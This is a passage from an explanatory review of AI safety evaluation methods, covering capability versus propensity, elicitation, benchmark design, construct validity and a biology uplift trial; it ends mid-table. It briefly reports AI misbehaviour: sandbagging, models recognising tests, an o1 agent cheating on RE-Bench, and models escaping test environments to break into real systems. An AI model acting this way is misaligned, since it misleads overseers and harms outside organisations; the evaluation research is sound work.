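# Methods for evaluating AI safety: capability, propensity, elicitation and honesty measures

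## What an AI safety evaluation measures

An AI safety evaluation gathers and interprets evidence about one stated property of an AI model or system. The property relates to harm that the model might do or help someone else do. Developers run evaluations before they release a model, and government institutes and independent auditors run them too. The results inform decisions about whether to release the model, to whom, and with what safeguards. Most current evaluations concern large language models, which are programs that learn from very large collections of text to continue whatever text they receive. These models can now hold conversations, write software and operate other programs.

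The most basic distinction in the field is between capability, what a model can do, and propensity, what it tends to do. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of the field's methods, illustrates this with a model that can write malicious code when directed to, but consistently does not do so unasked. A company worried about criminals among its customers will care most about the model's capability, while one that plans to let the model edit its software overnight, unsupervised, also needs to know about its propensity.

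A single score cannot show both what a model can do and what it tends to do. Suppose, hypothetically, that testers ask a model directly for malware 100 times and get a working program 80 times, then give it 100 ordinary programming jobs and find no harmful code. A less capable model might produce working malware for 40 of the 100 direct requests and insert harmful code in 40 of the 100 ordinary jobs. Both models average 40 percent, but the first is dangerous when a user wants malware, while the second is dangerous even when the user doesn't.

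Testing capability and propensity separately does not fully separate the two, because a model's propensities can affect its capability scores. Many developers train their models to refuse harmful requests. A model that refuses all 100 requests for malware scores zero, and so does a model that cannot program. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) finds that many existing propensity tests also confuse propensity with capability, or with refusals, whenever the test situations vary in difficulty.

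They also point out that more ability never lowers the chance of success at a task, whereas a tendency can be too strong or too weak. Their example offers a choice between \$10 for certain, a 50 percent chance of \$30 (worth \$15 on average), and a 1 percent chance of \$500 (worth \$5 on average). A very cautious model takes the \$10 and a reckless one takes the 1 percent chance, and both miss the option worth the most on average. Whether a higher score for risk aversion is better therefore depends on the task.

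### The basic terms

Strictly, a *model* is a trained network, consisting of an architecture and its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A *system* is the model plus whatever a developer adds to it, such as standing instructions, filters, searchable databases and, often, a scaffold. A *scaffold* is software that lets the model use tools, keep notes and act over many steps. It runs the commands that the model writes and returns the results as text. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) calls a language model inside a scaffold an LLM agent. A model alone can only answer questions about a hypothetical company's email, while an agent may have access to a real mailbox. A result about one does not automatically hold for the other, so an evaluation report has to state which one was tested.

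A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models, much as an examination board uses one paper for all candidates. An *evaluation* is wider. On Grey and Segerie's account it needs a specific property to assess, a method for gathering evidence about that property, and some way to reason from the evidence to a conclusion. A benchmark can supply the evidence, but it cannot settle what the evidence is evidence of. (Usage is loose, and plenty of authors call a single benchmark an evaluation.)

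Evaluators can rarely observe the harm that worries them, so they measure proxies for it. An explainer from CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, uses biological weapons as its example. Evaluators look at whether the model gives accurate laboratory information, or whether people with access to it plan faster than people without it. A model may do well on such a proxy while adding little to what an attacker could find through a search engine. Psychologists use the term *construct validity* for the degree to which a test measures the property it is meant to measure.

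*Capability* means what a model can do when it has suitable help and is trying. This definition follows a philosophical account, adopted in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), on which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". "Tried" means that the system's output is aimed at the task, rather than at declining it or answering some other question, and implies nothing about an inner life. "Reliably" excludes lucky guesses. The framework also separates competence, which is having the capability, from performance, which is showing it on a given occasion. Tests record performance, and evaluators infer competence from it.

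*Propensity* means how often a model behaves in a given way, over a stated range of situations, when it could do otherwise. The rate at which a coding model plants harmful code will differ between routine website repairs and jobs where a user has hinted that sabotage would be welcome, so a rate can't be interpreted without its range of situations. If a model cannot write malware, the absence of malware from its output is not evidence of a low propensity to write it. Some authors prefer the term "alignment evaluation" for tests of propensity, and some add further categories, such as Grey and Segerie's control evaluations, which check whether safeguards hold against a model that tries to defeat them. Some familiar terms involve both capability and propensity. Truthfulness, for example, requires both knowledge of the facts and a tendency to report them.

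*Elicitation* means getting a model to show what it can do, through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. More elicitation nearly always improves a capability test, but it can ruin a propensity test, because testers who coax a model into bad behaviour learn how it responds to coaxing and perhaps little about how it behaves without it.

### Behavioural and internal tests

Evaluators can collect evidence about either property in two ways. A behavioural test uses inputs and outputs only: the testers send the model a prompt, record what comes back and score it. An internal test looks at the weights, or at the *activations*, the numbers that the network computes on its way from a particular input to a particular output. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cross this distinction with the one between capability and propensity, which gives four kinds of assessment. For the model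 that can write malicious code, they might look like this:

| | Behavioural | Internal |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Ask for a program that exploits a known flaw, run it, and see whether it works | Check whether the activations register the flaw while the model reads the faulty code |
| Propensity | Hand over ordinary programming jobs and count those that come back with harmful code | Scan the activations for signs of planned sabotage while the model does ordinary jobs |

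Researchers usually do this scanning with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. As Grey and Segerie describe it, people write examples of the behaviour they fear, run the model on them, and train the probe to recognise the resulting activation patterns. The probe can then flag new material. The examples are the weak point, because the probe learns whatever separates them from harmless text, which may or may not be the intention to do harm.

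Behavioural tests measure what the model does, which is what people care about, and outsiders can run many of them without access to the weights. But identical outputs can have different causes. A model might give a blank answer to a request for malware because it does not know how to write it, because it is refusing, or because the prompt was badly worded, and evaluators cannot tell which from the answer alone. For now, they mostly have to accept this limitation. Grey and Segerie wrote in 2025 that the great majority of evaluations were behavioural. A year later, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young judged that practically all the useful ones still were, because researchers do not yet understand the insides of models well enough to assess safety from them.

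Training a model further to bring out a hidden skill is hard to classify, because it changes the model's weights but testers still judge the result by its outputs. Grey and Segerie count this as behavioural, which seems right, since the evidence is the model's behaviour.

### Why a success proves more than a failure

If a model writes a working exploit under fair conditions, testers know it can write one, even if later attempts fail. A failure is much weaker evidence about what the model can do. The model may lack the skill, or it may have lacked a tool, enough attempts or an instruction it could follow. It may also have underperformed deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging.

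A little notation shows why more testing narrows this gap without closing it. Let *s*(*c*) be the model's success rate under a set-up *c*, where a set-up fixes the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and any further training. (The training needs a limit, or the testers would be teaching the skill instead of uncovering it.) Capability concerns the best set-up that exists. Testers can only try some finite list *T*, and what they find obeys

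max *s*(*c*) over *c* in *T* ≤ max *s*(*c*) over all possible *c*.

Each set-up that evaluators add can raise the measured figure but never lower it. The figure is a lower bound on the model's ability, and the data don't show how far the true ability exceeds it. Grey and Segerie recall that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at first seemed unable to play the video game Minecraft. It could play once researchers built a suitable scaffold around it, without changing the model.

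Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds, because there is no principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out everything a model can do. Grey and Segerie, by contrast, describe tests for dangerous capabilities as giving upper bounds on risk. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Grey and Segerie accept later in the same review that no evaluation can prove a capability absent. Their "upper bound" is best read as a target that testers approach by trying hard to draw out a model's capabilities, not as a limit they have proved.

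A success on a test establishes a minimum level of capability only when testers can rule out memory and luck, because a model that saw the answers during training can reproduce them without being able to do anything new. The result may also not generalize beyond the test. Barnett and Thiergart note that if a system answers 60 percent of the cybersecurity questions in a test set, testers can expect a similar share on other questions from the same set, but real-world problems don't come from test sets, and performance on them might be much higher.

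Failing to draw out a dangerous ability can still be informative. Barnett and Thiergart allow an exception for misuse, at least in principle. Evaluators do not need to find everything a model could do if they are better than attackers at drawing out its abilities, because their failure is then good evidence that attackers will fail too. This holds only if evaluators really have that advantage, which shrinks against a well-funded state and mostly disappears if the weights leak and anyone can retrain the model. The exception also does not cover a system acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human tester managed to bring out.

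The asymmetry differs slightly for propensities. One act of sabotage shows that a model will sometimes commit sabotage, while a clean record sets only a statistical limit on the rate. If testers sample 1,000 ordinary jobs at random and find no sabotage, the true rate could still be about 0.3 percent, because at that rate 1,000 clean jobs would occur one time in twenty. A million jobs would then include about 3,000 acts of sabotage. Even this limit holds only if later jobs resemble the sample and the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Barnett and Thiergart similarly argue that honeypots, staged situations in which a system could apparently do harm without detection, can expose a badly behaved system, but that a system may pass because it recognised the test.

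### How the field developed

For most of the field's history, AI researchers used benchmarks to test ability. Grey and Segerie trace computer vision benchmarks from MNIST, a set of 70,000 handwritten digits released in 1998, to ImageNet, which appeared in 2009 with 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. Benchmarks for language models included GLUE, a 2018 test of language understanding, and MMLU, a 2020 multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. These tests let researchers compare results, so a team that reported 98 percent on MNIST had done better at recognizing handwritten digits than a team that reported 95 percent.

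Tests for harm also existed by the early 2020s, but they mainly covered everyday failings such as racial and gender bias, abusive language and the recitation of copyrighted text. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) sought to extend testing to much larger harms, on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The group, which included researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research centres, observed that very few existing tests addressed harms on that scale.

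They proposed dangerous-capability evaluations, to test whether a model could cause extreme harm, and alignment evaluations, to test whether it had the propensity to do so. They listed nine dangerous capabilities: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is under test) and self-proliferation (escaping its local environment and running further AI systems elsewhere). Alignment evaluations would test, among other things, whether a model pursues goals that nobody gave it, seeks power, resists shutdown or can be drawn into collusion with other AI systems. Deception is on the capability list as the ability to construct a believable falsehood and keep track of what to withhold, while alignment evaluations would test whether a model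 uses that ability.

Shevlane and colleagues linked capability and alignment evaluations through a rule of thumb. Developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm *on the assumption* that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. Only very strong controls against misuse, together with very strong assurance from alignment evaluations, would then justify deployment. The case for deploying such a model therefore depends in large part on propensity results, yet Shevlane and colleagues expected comprehensive alignment evaluations to be the hardest to build. In their example, a model's assertion that it does not object to being shut down gives no evidence about what it would do with a real opportunity to prevent it. They also warned that capability tests may miss "capability overhang", abilities that a model has and the research community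 has not noticed.

Capability tests came first. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on auditing AI agents, traces the development of evaluations from those tests to Google DeepMind's 2024 tests of its Gemini models for persuasion, cybersecurity and self-proliferation, and then to tests of whether models strategically deceive their evaluators. In 2025, Grey and Segerie listed honesty, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), deception and power-seeking as propensities that need their own evaluations.

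Measurement theory has developed more slowly. At the end of 2024, Barnett and Thiergart wrote that the field lacked even theoretical approaches for measuring the propensities that matter most. In February 2026, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues presented what they describe as the first formal framework for measuring propensities and tried it on four modest ones, including risk aversion and giving opinions beyond one's knowledge. In October 2026, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extended the approach to further traits from psychometric work on AI. This work advances the mathematics of measuring propensities, but it does not yet meet Barnett and Thiergart's objection, which concerned what a capable and badly aligned system would do in situations unlike any test. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young still expect demand for such measurements to grow, because propensities matter more as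 models become capable of a wider range of dangerous acts.

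## Choosing which kind of evaluation to run

Evaluators most often measure capability and propensity, but a test also has to suit its purpose. A company needs one test to find out what its new model can do before it adds filters, and a different test to find out whether the filters work. Several groups have published classifications of evaluations that can help with this choice. The classifications overlap a good deal, but their differences can lead an evaluator to choose different tests.

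### How the published classifications differ

Grey and Segerie sort evaluations by property, technique and framework. The properties are capability, propensity and control (safeguards against an uncooperative model), and the techniques are the behavioural and internal techniques described above. A framework is a set of rules for making decisions from results. For example, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stricter testing and stronger safety measures as a model's dangerous capabilities grow.

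The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, from an industry body of AI developers, sorts pre-release tests by method and by objective. Its methods are benchmarks, red-teaming (a structured search for flaws, in which testers often play the part of an attacker) and controlled trials with human participants. Its objectives are these:

- A *maximal capability evaluation* measures the most a model can do before the developer adds guardrails.
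- A *safeguard evaluation* measures how much of that ability people can still reach once the guardrails are in place.
- An *uplift study* measures how much better people perform a risky task with the model than without it.

Suppose a model without guardrails writes working malware for 80 of 100 requests, and the released version does so for 5. The 80 is the better estimate of what a thief could get from stolen weights, and the 5 of what an ordinary customer can get.

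The Forum's three objectives leave out propensity. Its brief defines safety evaluations as covering behaviours as well as capabilities, but the objectives concern only harmful abilities and people's access to them. An evaluator who followed them might never check whether a coding agent plants harmful code unasked. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's four-cell table (behavioural or internal, capability or propensity) covers that check but not uplift, because every cell describes the model alone. Uplift also depends on the person using the model, the task, and what that person could have used instead.

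The same test can also fall into different categories depending on the classification. If testers send 100 harmful requests to a released model and count the refusals, Grey and Segerie would call this measuring a propensity not to produce harmful content. The Forum would call it a safeguard evaluation. The label affects the design, because someone measuring a propensity will want requests that resemble those of real users, while someone testing a safeguard will want the most cunning requests an attacker might devise. A model could refuse 99 percent of the ordinary requests and 40 percent of the cunning ones, so reporting either figure as "the refusal rate" would mislead.

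A smaller disagreement concerns how much effort evaluators should put into elicitation. Grey and Segerie reserve maximum effort for dangerous capabilities and would test other capabilities with the help the model will get in practice. The Forum would set even the maximum according to a particular threat, such as a thief who has the weights but lacks the computing power to retrain the model. The Forum's rule seems better, since nobody can test against an attacker with unlimited resources.

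### Capabilities, propensities and affordances in the EU Code

The European Union has its own classification, in a voluntary code that helps developers show they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the code came out on 10 July 2025, and in September 2026 the page listed no later version. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, which applies to developers of the most advanced models.

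That chapter, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, divides possible sources of large-scale risk into three groups:

| Group | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Model capabilities | 14 | Offensive cyber skills, weapons acquisition, manipulation, long-range planning, recognising an evaluation, automating AI research |
| Model propensities | 10 | Misalignment with human intent, hallucination, discriminatory bias, lawlessness, power-seeking, collusion with other AI systems |
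| Model affordances and other sources | 13 | Access to tools, level of human oversight, ease of removing guardrails, release strategy, number of users |

The chapter defines propensities as "inclinations or tendencies of a model to exhibit some behaviours or patterns". An *affordance* is something that a model's surroundings allow it to do. If a company connects its chatbot to the payroll system, the chatbot's capabilities and propensities stay the same, but it can now do far more damage. The third group also includes the number and motivation of potential attackers, which no test of a model can measure.

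Like Shevlane and colleagues, the Code lists deception as both a capability and a propensity. Other entries fit the distinction less well. The Code lists unreliable performance as a propensity, although on the definition used here reliable success is part of having a capability. It also lists hallucination as a propensity, and CSET uses hallucination as its example of one, but hallucination depends partly on capability because a model that knows more has fewer gaps to fill with made-up information.

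The Code expects developers to elicit propensities as well as capabilities. Elicitation can measure how badly a model behaves under pressure from a hostile user, but not how often it misbehaves unprompted, so developers need to report the elicited and unprompted rates separately.

### Where capability and propensity overlap

Truthfulness measures can easily mix the two properties. Grey and Segerie point out that a model may become more truthful only because it knows more, with no change in its honesty. Its honesty could even fall. Suppose an old model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and states 57 of them correctly, while its successor knows 90 and states 63 correctly, and both answer falsely whenever they do not know. The truthfulness score rises from 57 to 63 percent, but the share of known answers that the model reports correctly drops from 95 to 70 percent.

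Many common measures of good behaviour depend on ability. A model will score higher on helpfulness as it becomes more skilled, even if its inclination to help stays the same. The effect of skill on harmlessness scores is harder to predict. If the inclination to do harm stays the same, a more skilled model may do worse damage when it misbehaves, which lowers its score, but it may also hide the damage better, which raises the score. A rise in harmlessness scores across several generations of models therefore isn't good evidence that the models' inclinations have improved.

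Some propensities depend much less on ability. For example, once a model has found a mistake in its own work, telling the user takes hardly any more skill than keeping quiet. A test built on such choices comes closer to measuring propensity alone.

A model's propensities can also distort its capability scores. Grey and Segerie describe a run on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from the evaluation organisation METR, in which an agent built on OpenAI's o1 model cheated instead of solving the task. The run could not show whether the agent had the research skill, because the agent had not used it.

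The distinction is still useful, because capability and propensity are different causes of behaviour. A raw score usually reflects both, so an evaluator who wants to measure one has to hold the other constant. To measure capability, the evaluator tests a version of the model that does not refuse. Under the Code, developers should give their evaluators the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" one if it exists. To measure propensity, the evaluator counts only the cases where the model has shown that it could have acted either way. In the truthfulness example, this would mean scoring the new model only on the 90 questions it can answer. Both methods are imperfect, because further training to remove refusals may change other things about a model, and establishing what a model knows is hard.

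### From a claim to a test

The classifications are most useful as a checklist of things to settle before testing begins. An evaluator can work through them in this order:

1. **Write down the claim.** It should be a sentence that could turn out to be false. "The model is safe" is too vague to test. "A customer without programming experience cannot get working malware from the released version" will do.
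2. **Name the property.** It might be a capability, a propensity, the strength of a safeguard or an effect on people. If the claim involves two of these, it needs two tests.
3. **State the conditions.** These include the version of the model, its tools, its guardrails, the time allowed and the number of attempts. The Code asks developers to match the way they expect people to use the model, including the scaffold around it.
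4. **Name the actor.** A bored teenager, a criminal group and a state will get different things out of the same model. For misuse, the Code asks evaluators to be at least as good at elicitation as the attackers in the scenario. In other cases the actor is an ordinary customer, or the model itself.
5. **Say what result would refute the claim.** Evaluators should do this before they see any data. If they would keep believing the claim whatever the result, the test is not worth running.

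The last step is hardest for claims that a model *could* do something, because failures are weak evidence against them. Evaluators can address this by specifying an effect size and a time limit. For example, "could help" might become "at least doubles the share of people who finish within eight weeks". How large an effect should worry a developer is a separate decision, which is part of setting the thresholds for release.

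### One claim, five tests

Take the claim "This model could help a novice do laboratory work", made by someone worried about biological weapons. It names an actor but leaves the property and the conditions open. At least five different tests could claim to address it, each by way of a narrower statement:

| Test | Narrower claim | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge benchmark | The model answers written questions about laboratory work as well as trained biologists do | Scores well below the biologists' on questions it has not seen before |
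| Agent task | The model can plan a procedure and choose the materials by itself | Repeated failure with good tools and plenty of attempts |
| Controlled trial | Novices with the model are at least twice as likely to finish the work as novices without it | A range of plausible effects that lies wholly below a doubling |
| Safeguard test | Novices cannot get hazardous help from the released version | A way round the guardrails that a novice could find |
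| Propensity test | The released model rarely volunteers hazardous help during ordinary biology questions | Frequent hazardous suggestions that nobody asked for |

A knowledge benchmark is cheap and quick to run. If the testers have made a proper effort to draw out what the model knows, a model that still gets most of the answers wrong is unlikely to help a user much more than a search engine would. A high score is harder to interpret, because it does not show that a novice would know what to ask, notice a wrong answer, or be able to carry out the instructions by hand.

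An agent task is closer to real work because the model has to organize its knowledge and act on it. But the agent works alone, while the claim is about helping a person. An agent might fail at a step any novice could manage, such as looking at a dish and noticing something has gone wrong, or it might write an excellent plan that a novice could not follow. Its success or failure therefore doesn't establish whether a novice would do better with the model's help than alone.

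A safeguard test does not measure how useful a model's help would be. A model might refuse every hazardous request and still have the knowledge to answer, which would matter if someone stole the weights. Another model's safeguards might fail constantly, but the help it gave could be worthless. The Forum separates tests for general weaknesses, such as a trick that bypasses all of a model's safeguards, from tests in a single field. A developer worried about novices in a laboratory needs both, because a general trick would also bypass the safeguards on biology.

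The propensity test is the least relevant of the five if the novice intends harm, because they will ask for what they want. It matters more for accidents, such as when a model makes a dangerous suggestion to a student who means no harm. A model with no biology capability would pass the test easily.

Only a controlled trial measures how much a model actually helps people. In the Forum's example, one group uses a model and the other uses web search, and the trial compares how many steps of a procedure each group completes. The comparison group is essential because some novices will succeed without a model. Such trials are slow and expensive, which is a reason to run the benchmark first and hold a trial only if the model does well on it.

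### A controlled trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. Everyone could use the internet, but one group of 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 people could not use any language models. Earlier hands-on studies involved ten people or fewer, or covered only short tasks.

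Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received goals but no instructions, apart from safety training and a four-hour lesson in using language models, which everyone took before random assignment. The five tasks together modelled a workflow with both legitimate and dangerous uses, and three of them formed the core sequence. The researchers preregistered completion of that sequence as their main measure, and the people who judged success did not know which group each participant was in.

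Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 with the internet only (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of finishing by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Under the narrower claim in the table, the trial neither confirms nor rules out a doubling.

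Other results suggest a modest benefit. On one core task, 68.8 percent of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because people who get ahead early in a procedure tend to stay ahead.

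Hong and colleagues also pooled the five tasks in a statistical model, because so few people had finished the core sequence. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability of some benefit is roughly 85 percent, but the researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

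The main difficulty is that so few people finished. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent. Evaluators could use fewer people by setting easier tasks or counting partial progress, but partial progress is a weaker proxy for the harm they worry about.

The trial results still contrast sharply with benchmark scores. Leading models had outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, and the researchers chose the models for the trial partly because of such scores. In the laboratory, the models often gave participants wrong information on one task that required precise technical detail. Participants with models asked for their first materials sooner than those without, but asked for the right materials at about the same rate. Both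 groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial's conditions limit how far its result applies to other cases. The models ran without the developers' safety classifiers, which screen for hazardous content, so the result is not evidence about how well those classifiers work. The participants were novices who wrote their own prompts, and an experienced biologist might have got much more out of the same models. The result also does not carry over to models released since the summer of 2025, which would need their own trial.

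## Designing a benchmark that measures what it claims to measure

The written biology tests that models passed before Hong and colleagues' trial may have measured knowledge well, but it would be a mistake to treat the scores as a measure of how much models help in a laboratory. Benchmark designers can do a good deal to make such mistakes less likely.

Official guidance on benchmark evaluations is new and still provisional. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, its guidance on automated benchmark evaluations, as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, invited comments until 31 March. The draft covers how to choose objectives and benchmarks, run the tests, and analyse and report the results. In July, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) still cited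 that initial draft. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, produced this guide for outside evaluators. It mostly covers capability tests that a computer can grade, and it does not cover propensity tests.

### From a harm to a set of items

Suppose evaluators worry about unskilled criminals using a model to steal customer data from small online shops. They could measure the share of known flaws in common web-shop software that the model can exploit, working as an agent without human help, because "cyber skill" is too vague to test. The designers should state that this measure leaves out discovering new flaws and tricking the shop's staff.

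Many published benchmarks lack an agreed definition of what they measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78 percent of the benchmark papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness" is a typical example. Where no agreed definition exists, Bean and colleagues suggest that designers at least state what the property excludes, for example that repeating a memorised answer does not count as reasoning.

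The tasks should match the steps that would lead to the harm. To steal data from an online shop, for example, a criminal would have to identify the shop's software, choose a flaw, write a program that exploits it and copy out the data. Designers can write a task for each step and score each one separately, which shows where a model gets stuck. A multiple-choice quiz about computer security would be cheaper, but the designers would need evidence that quiz scores predict successful break-ins. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used complete real-world tasks.

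A benchmark's items are a sample of all the tasks its designers could have set. For the web-shop benchmark, they might list 1,200 published flaws in five products and draw 40 at random from each, which gives 200 items. Only 17 percent of the reviewed benchmarks used any random sampling, and 12 percent took all their items from whatever data was readily available. Bean and colleagues show the danger with AIME, a school mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score is a poor guide to how it handles awkward ones.

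Next the designers fix the scoring rule, the tools and the computing budget. They could plant a secret string in each shop's database and count an item as solved if the agent returns it. The agent might get a command line, a browser, two hours and \$10 of computing. A change to any of these can change the score, so they are part of the benchmark. The creators of GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, gave their own model a calculator so that arithmetic slips would not count against its reasoning. Bean and colleagues would go further and accept an unevaluated expression as the answer, because otherwise scores will depend on whether testers supply a calculator.

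Every model should be graded in the same way. The Network points out that prompts can differ between models if the aim is to find each model's best performance, because a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. It also warns that automatic grading pushes designers towards properties that a machine can score easily, and recommends comparing the automatic grades with human judgements on a representative sample of answers.

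Agents also need to be tested in an isolated environment. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had broken into real organisations' systems during misconfigured evaluations. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* mentions reports of another case, in which OpenAI models escaped their test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. An agent told to break into a shop may attack anything it can reach, so the shops should be copies on a network with no route to the internet. Before each run, testers should confirm that they can't reach an outside address from the agent's machine, and during the run they should monitor its traffic. Isolation also helps keep the score valid, since an agent with internet access might look up a published solution.

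A score of 25 percent on the benchmark is hard to interpret without a human baseline. If novices with a search engine solve 2 percent of the items and professional security testers solve 60 percent, a model that scores 25 percent could substantially help a novice. If the novices already solve 25 percent, it probably could not. The human participants need the same tools and time as the model, and there must be enough of them for a reliable baseline. About a third of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review included a comparison with humans.

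A pilot on a few weak and strong models will show which items are too easy or too hard to separate them. The designers should also read the failed attempts. If a model exploits a security flaw but is marked wrong because it returned a secret string inside a sentence, the item is testing whether the model follows the answer format. The designers should publish any resulting changes to the items or prompts, with the reasons for them.

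An audit then checks the items themselves. Someone who did not write an item tries to solve it and checks whether the grader accepts different correct solutions and rejects wrong ones. Auditors should look at items that models pass as well as items they fail, because a faulty grader can also give credit for wrong solutions.

Finally, the designers keep some items private. They might choose 50 of the 200 at random before publication and run them only on machines they control. They can also put a canary string in the 150 public items. This unique piece of text lets developers find the benchmark in their training data and remove it. NIST has built an evaluation programme, AITE, that also keeps test data from models before they are tested, according to PYMNTS.

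### Testing for construct validity

Careful design makes construct validity more likely, but designers still need evidence for it. NIST lists construct validity among the open questions of AI measurement science because claims about what a system can do often don't match what the benchmark measured. Psychologists check for it in several ways. Content validity means that the items cover all the important parts of the property, which experts can judge by reading them. Predictive validity means that scores forecast later performance, as when models that do well on the web-shop benchmark also do well on newly built shops.

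Two further checks compare a benchmark with other benchmarks. Two tests of the same property should rank models in a similar order (convergent validity), while tests of different properties should agree less closely on the order (discriminant validity). The usual statistic is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order, 0 when the orders have no consistent relation, and −1 when one order reverses the other.

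Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied both checks to 53 models and 56 benchmarks, eight of which they removed because of technical problems. They grouped the benchmarks by the property they claim to measure. Capability benchmarks in the same group ranked models consistently, but safety benchmarks often did not. In the refusal, safety-detection and bias groups, many pairs of benchmarks had correlations that were near zero or negative. Two bias benchmarks can therefore give opposite results about which of two models is less biased.

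The capability benchmarks had the opposite problem. Tests of knowledge and tests of reasoning agreed with each other about as well as tests of reasoning agreed among themselves. Desai and colleagues confirmed this on individual answers with a simple model from psychological testing, in which

P(model *i* answers item *j* correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a*ᵢ − *d*ⱼ)),

where *a*ᵢ is the model's ability and *d*ⱼ is the item's difficulty. They fitted it to pairs of benchmarks, once with a single ability per model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark, and then predicted answers that they had held back. If the benchmarks measure different things, separate abilities should predict better. For a knowledge test paired with a reasoning test, the improvement was no larger than for two reasoning tests. It was much larger when they paired a refusal benchmark with an over-refusal benchmark, which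 tests whether a model turns down harmless requests. Those two kinds of test do measure different things, and models that do well on one tend to do badly on the other.

A benchmark's format can affect how it ranks models more than its subject does. Desai and colleagues predicted how strongly two benchmarks correlate from whether they shared an answer-and-scoring format and whether they tested for the same property. Sharing a format had about twice the effect of sharing a property (0.275 against 0.138). When they grouped formats only by whether a judge model (a language model that grades the answers) was used, the effect of sharing a property disappeared. A developer who reports three safety scores from the same judge may therefore have less independent evidence than it seems.

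They also tested whether individual benchmarks were mislabeled. For each one, they calculated its average absolute correlation with other benchmarks that share its label, then with benchmarks under the label that might fit better. They subtracted the first average from the second. For the accuracy score on BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, the average was 0.15 higher with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks (95 percent interval 0.07 to 0.23).

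In one item from the bias benchmark BBQ, a short passage mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't say. A model that picks John may have absorbed a stereotype, or it may be bad at recognizing when a passage lacks the answer. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers publish with a new commercial model.

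Two benchmarks for the same property can agree weakly without either being faulty if they measure different parts of it. Doctors, for example, score a newborn's condition by adding up five signs, including heart rate and muscle tone, that need not rise and fall together. "Bias" may also have several such parts. If so, designers should report them separately, because a single score would hide which part had changed.

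### The safetywashing test

A safety benchmark may also rank models mainly by how capable they are. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, devised a test for this. Their title is their word for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. The test has three steps:

1. Run a set of models on many ordinary capability benchmarks. Rescale each benchmark so that its scores have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and call model *i*'s rescaled score on benchmark *j* *B*ᵢⱼ.
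2. Combine the scores into one number per model, *C*ᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*B*ᵢⱼ. Principal component analysis supplies the weights *w*ⱼ. It picks the set of weights, with squares adding up to 1, that spreads the models out as widely as possible.
3. Calculate Spearman's correlation between *C* and the models' scores on the safety benchmark, after arranging those scores so that higher means safer.

Ren and colleagues used 12 capability benchmarks and 26 chat models. The single number *C* accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the capability scores. They then correlated it with dozens of safety measures, including these:

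| Benchmark | What it is meant to measure, or its use in safety research | Correlation with general capability |
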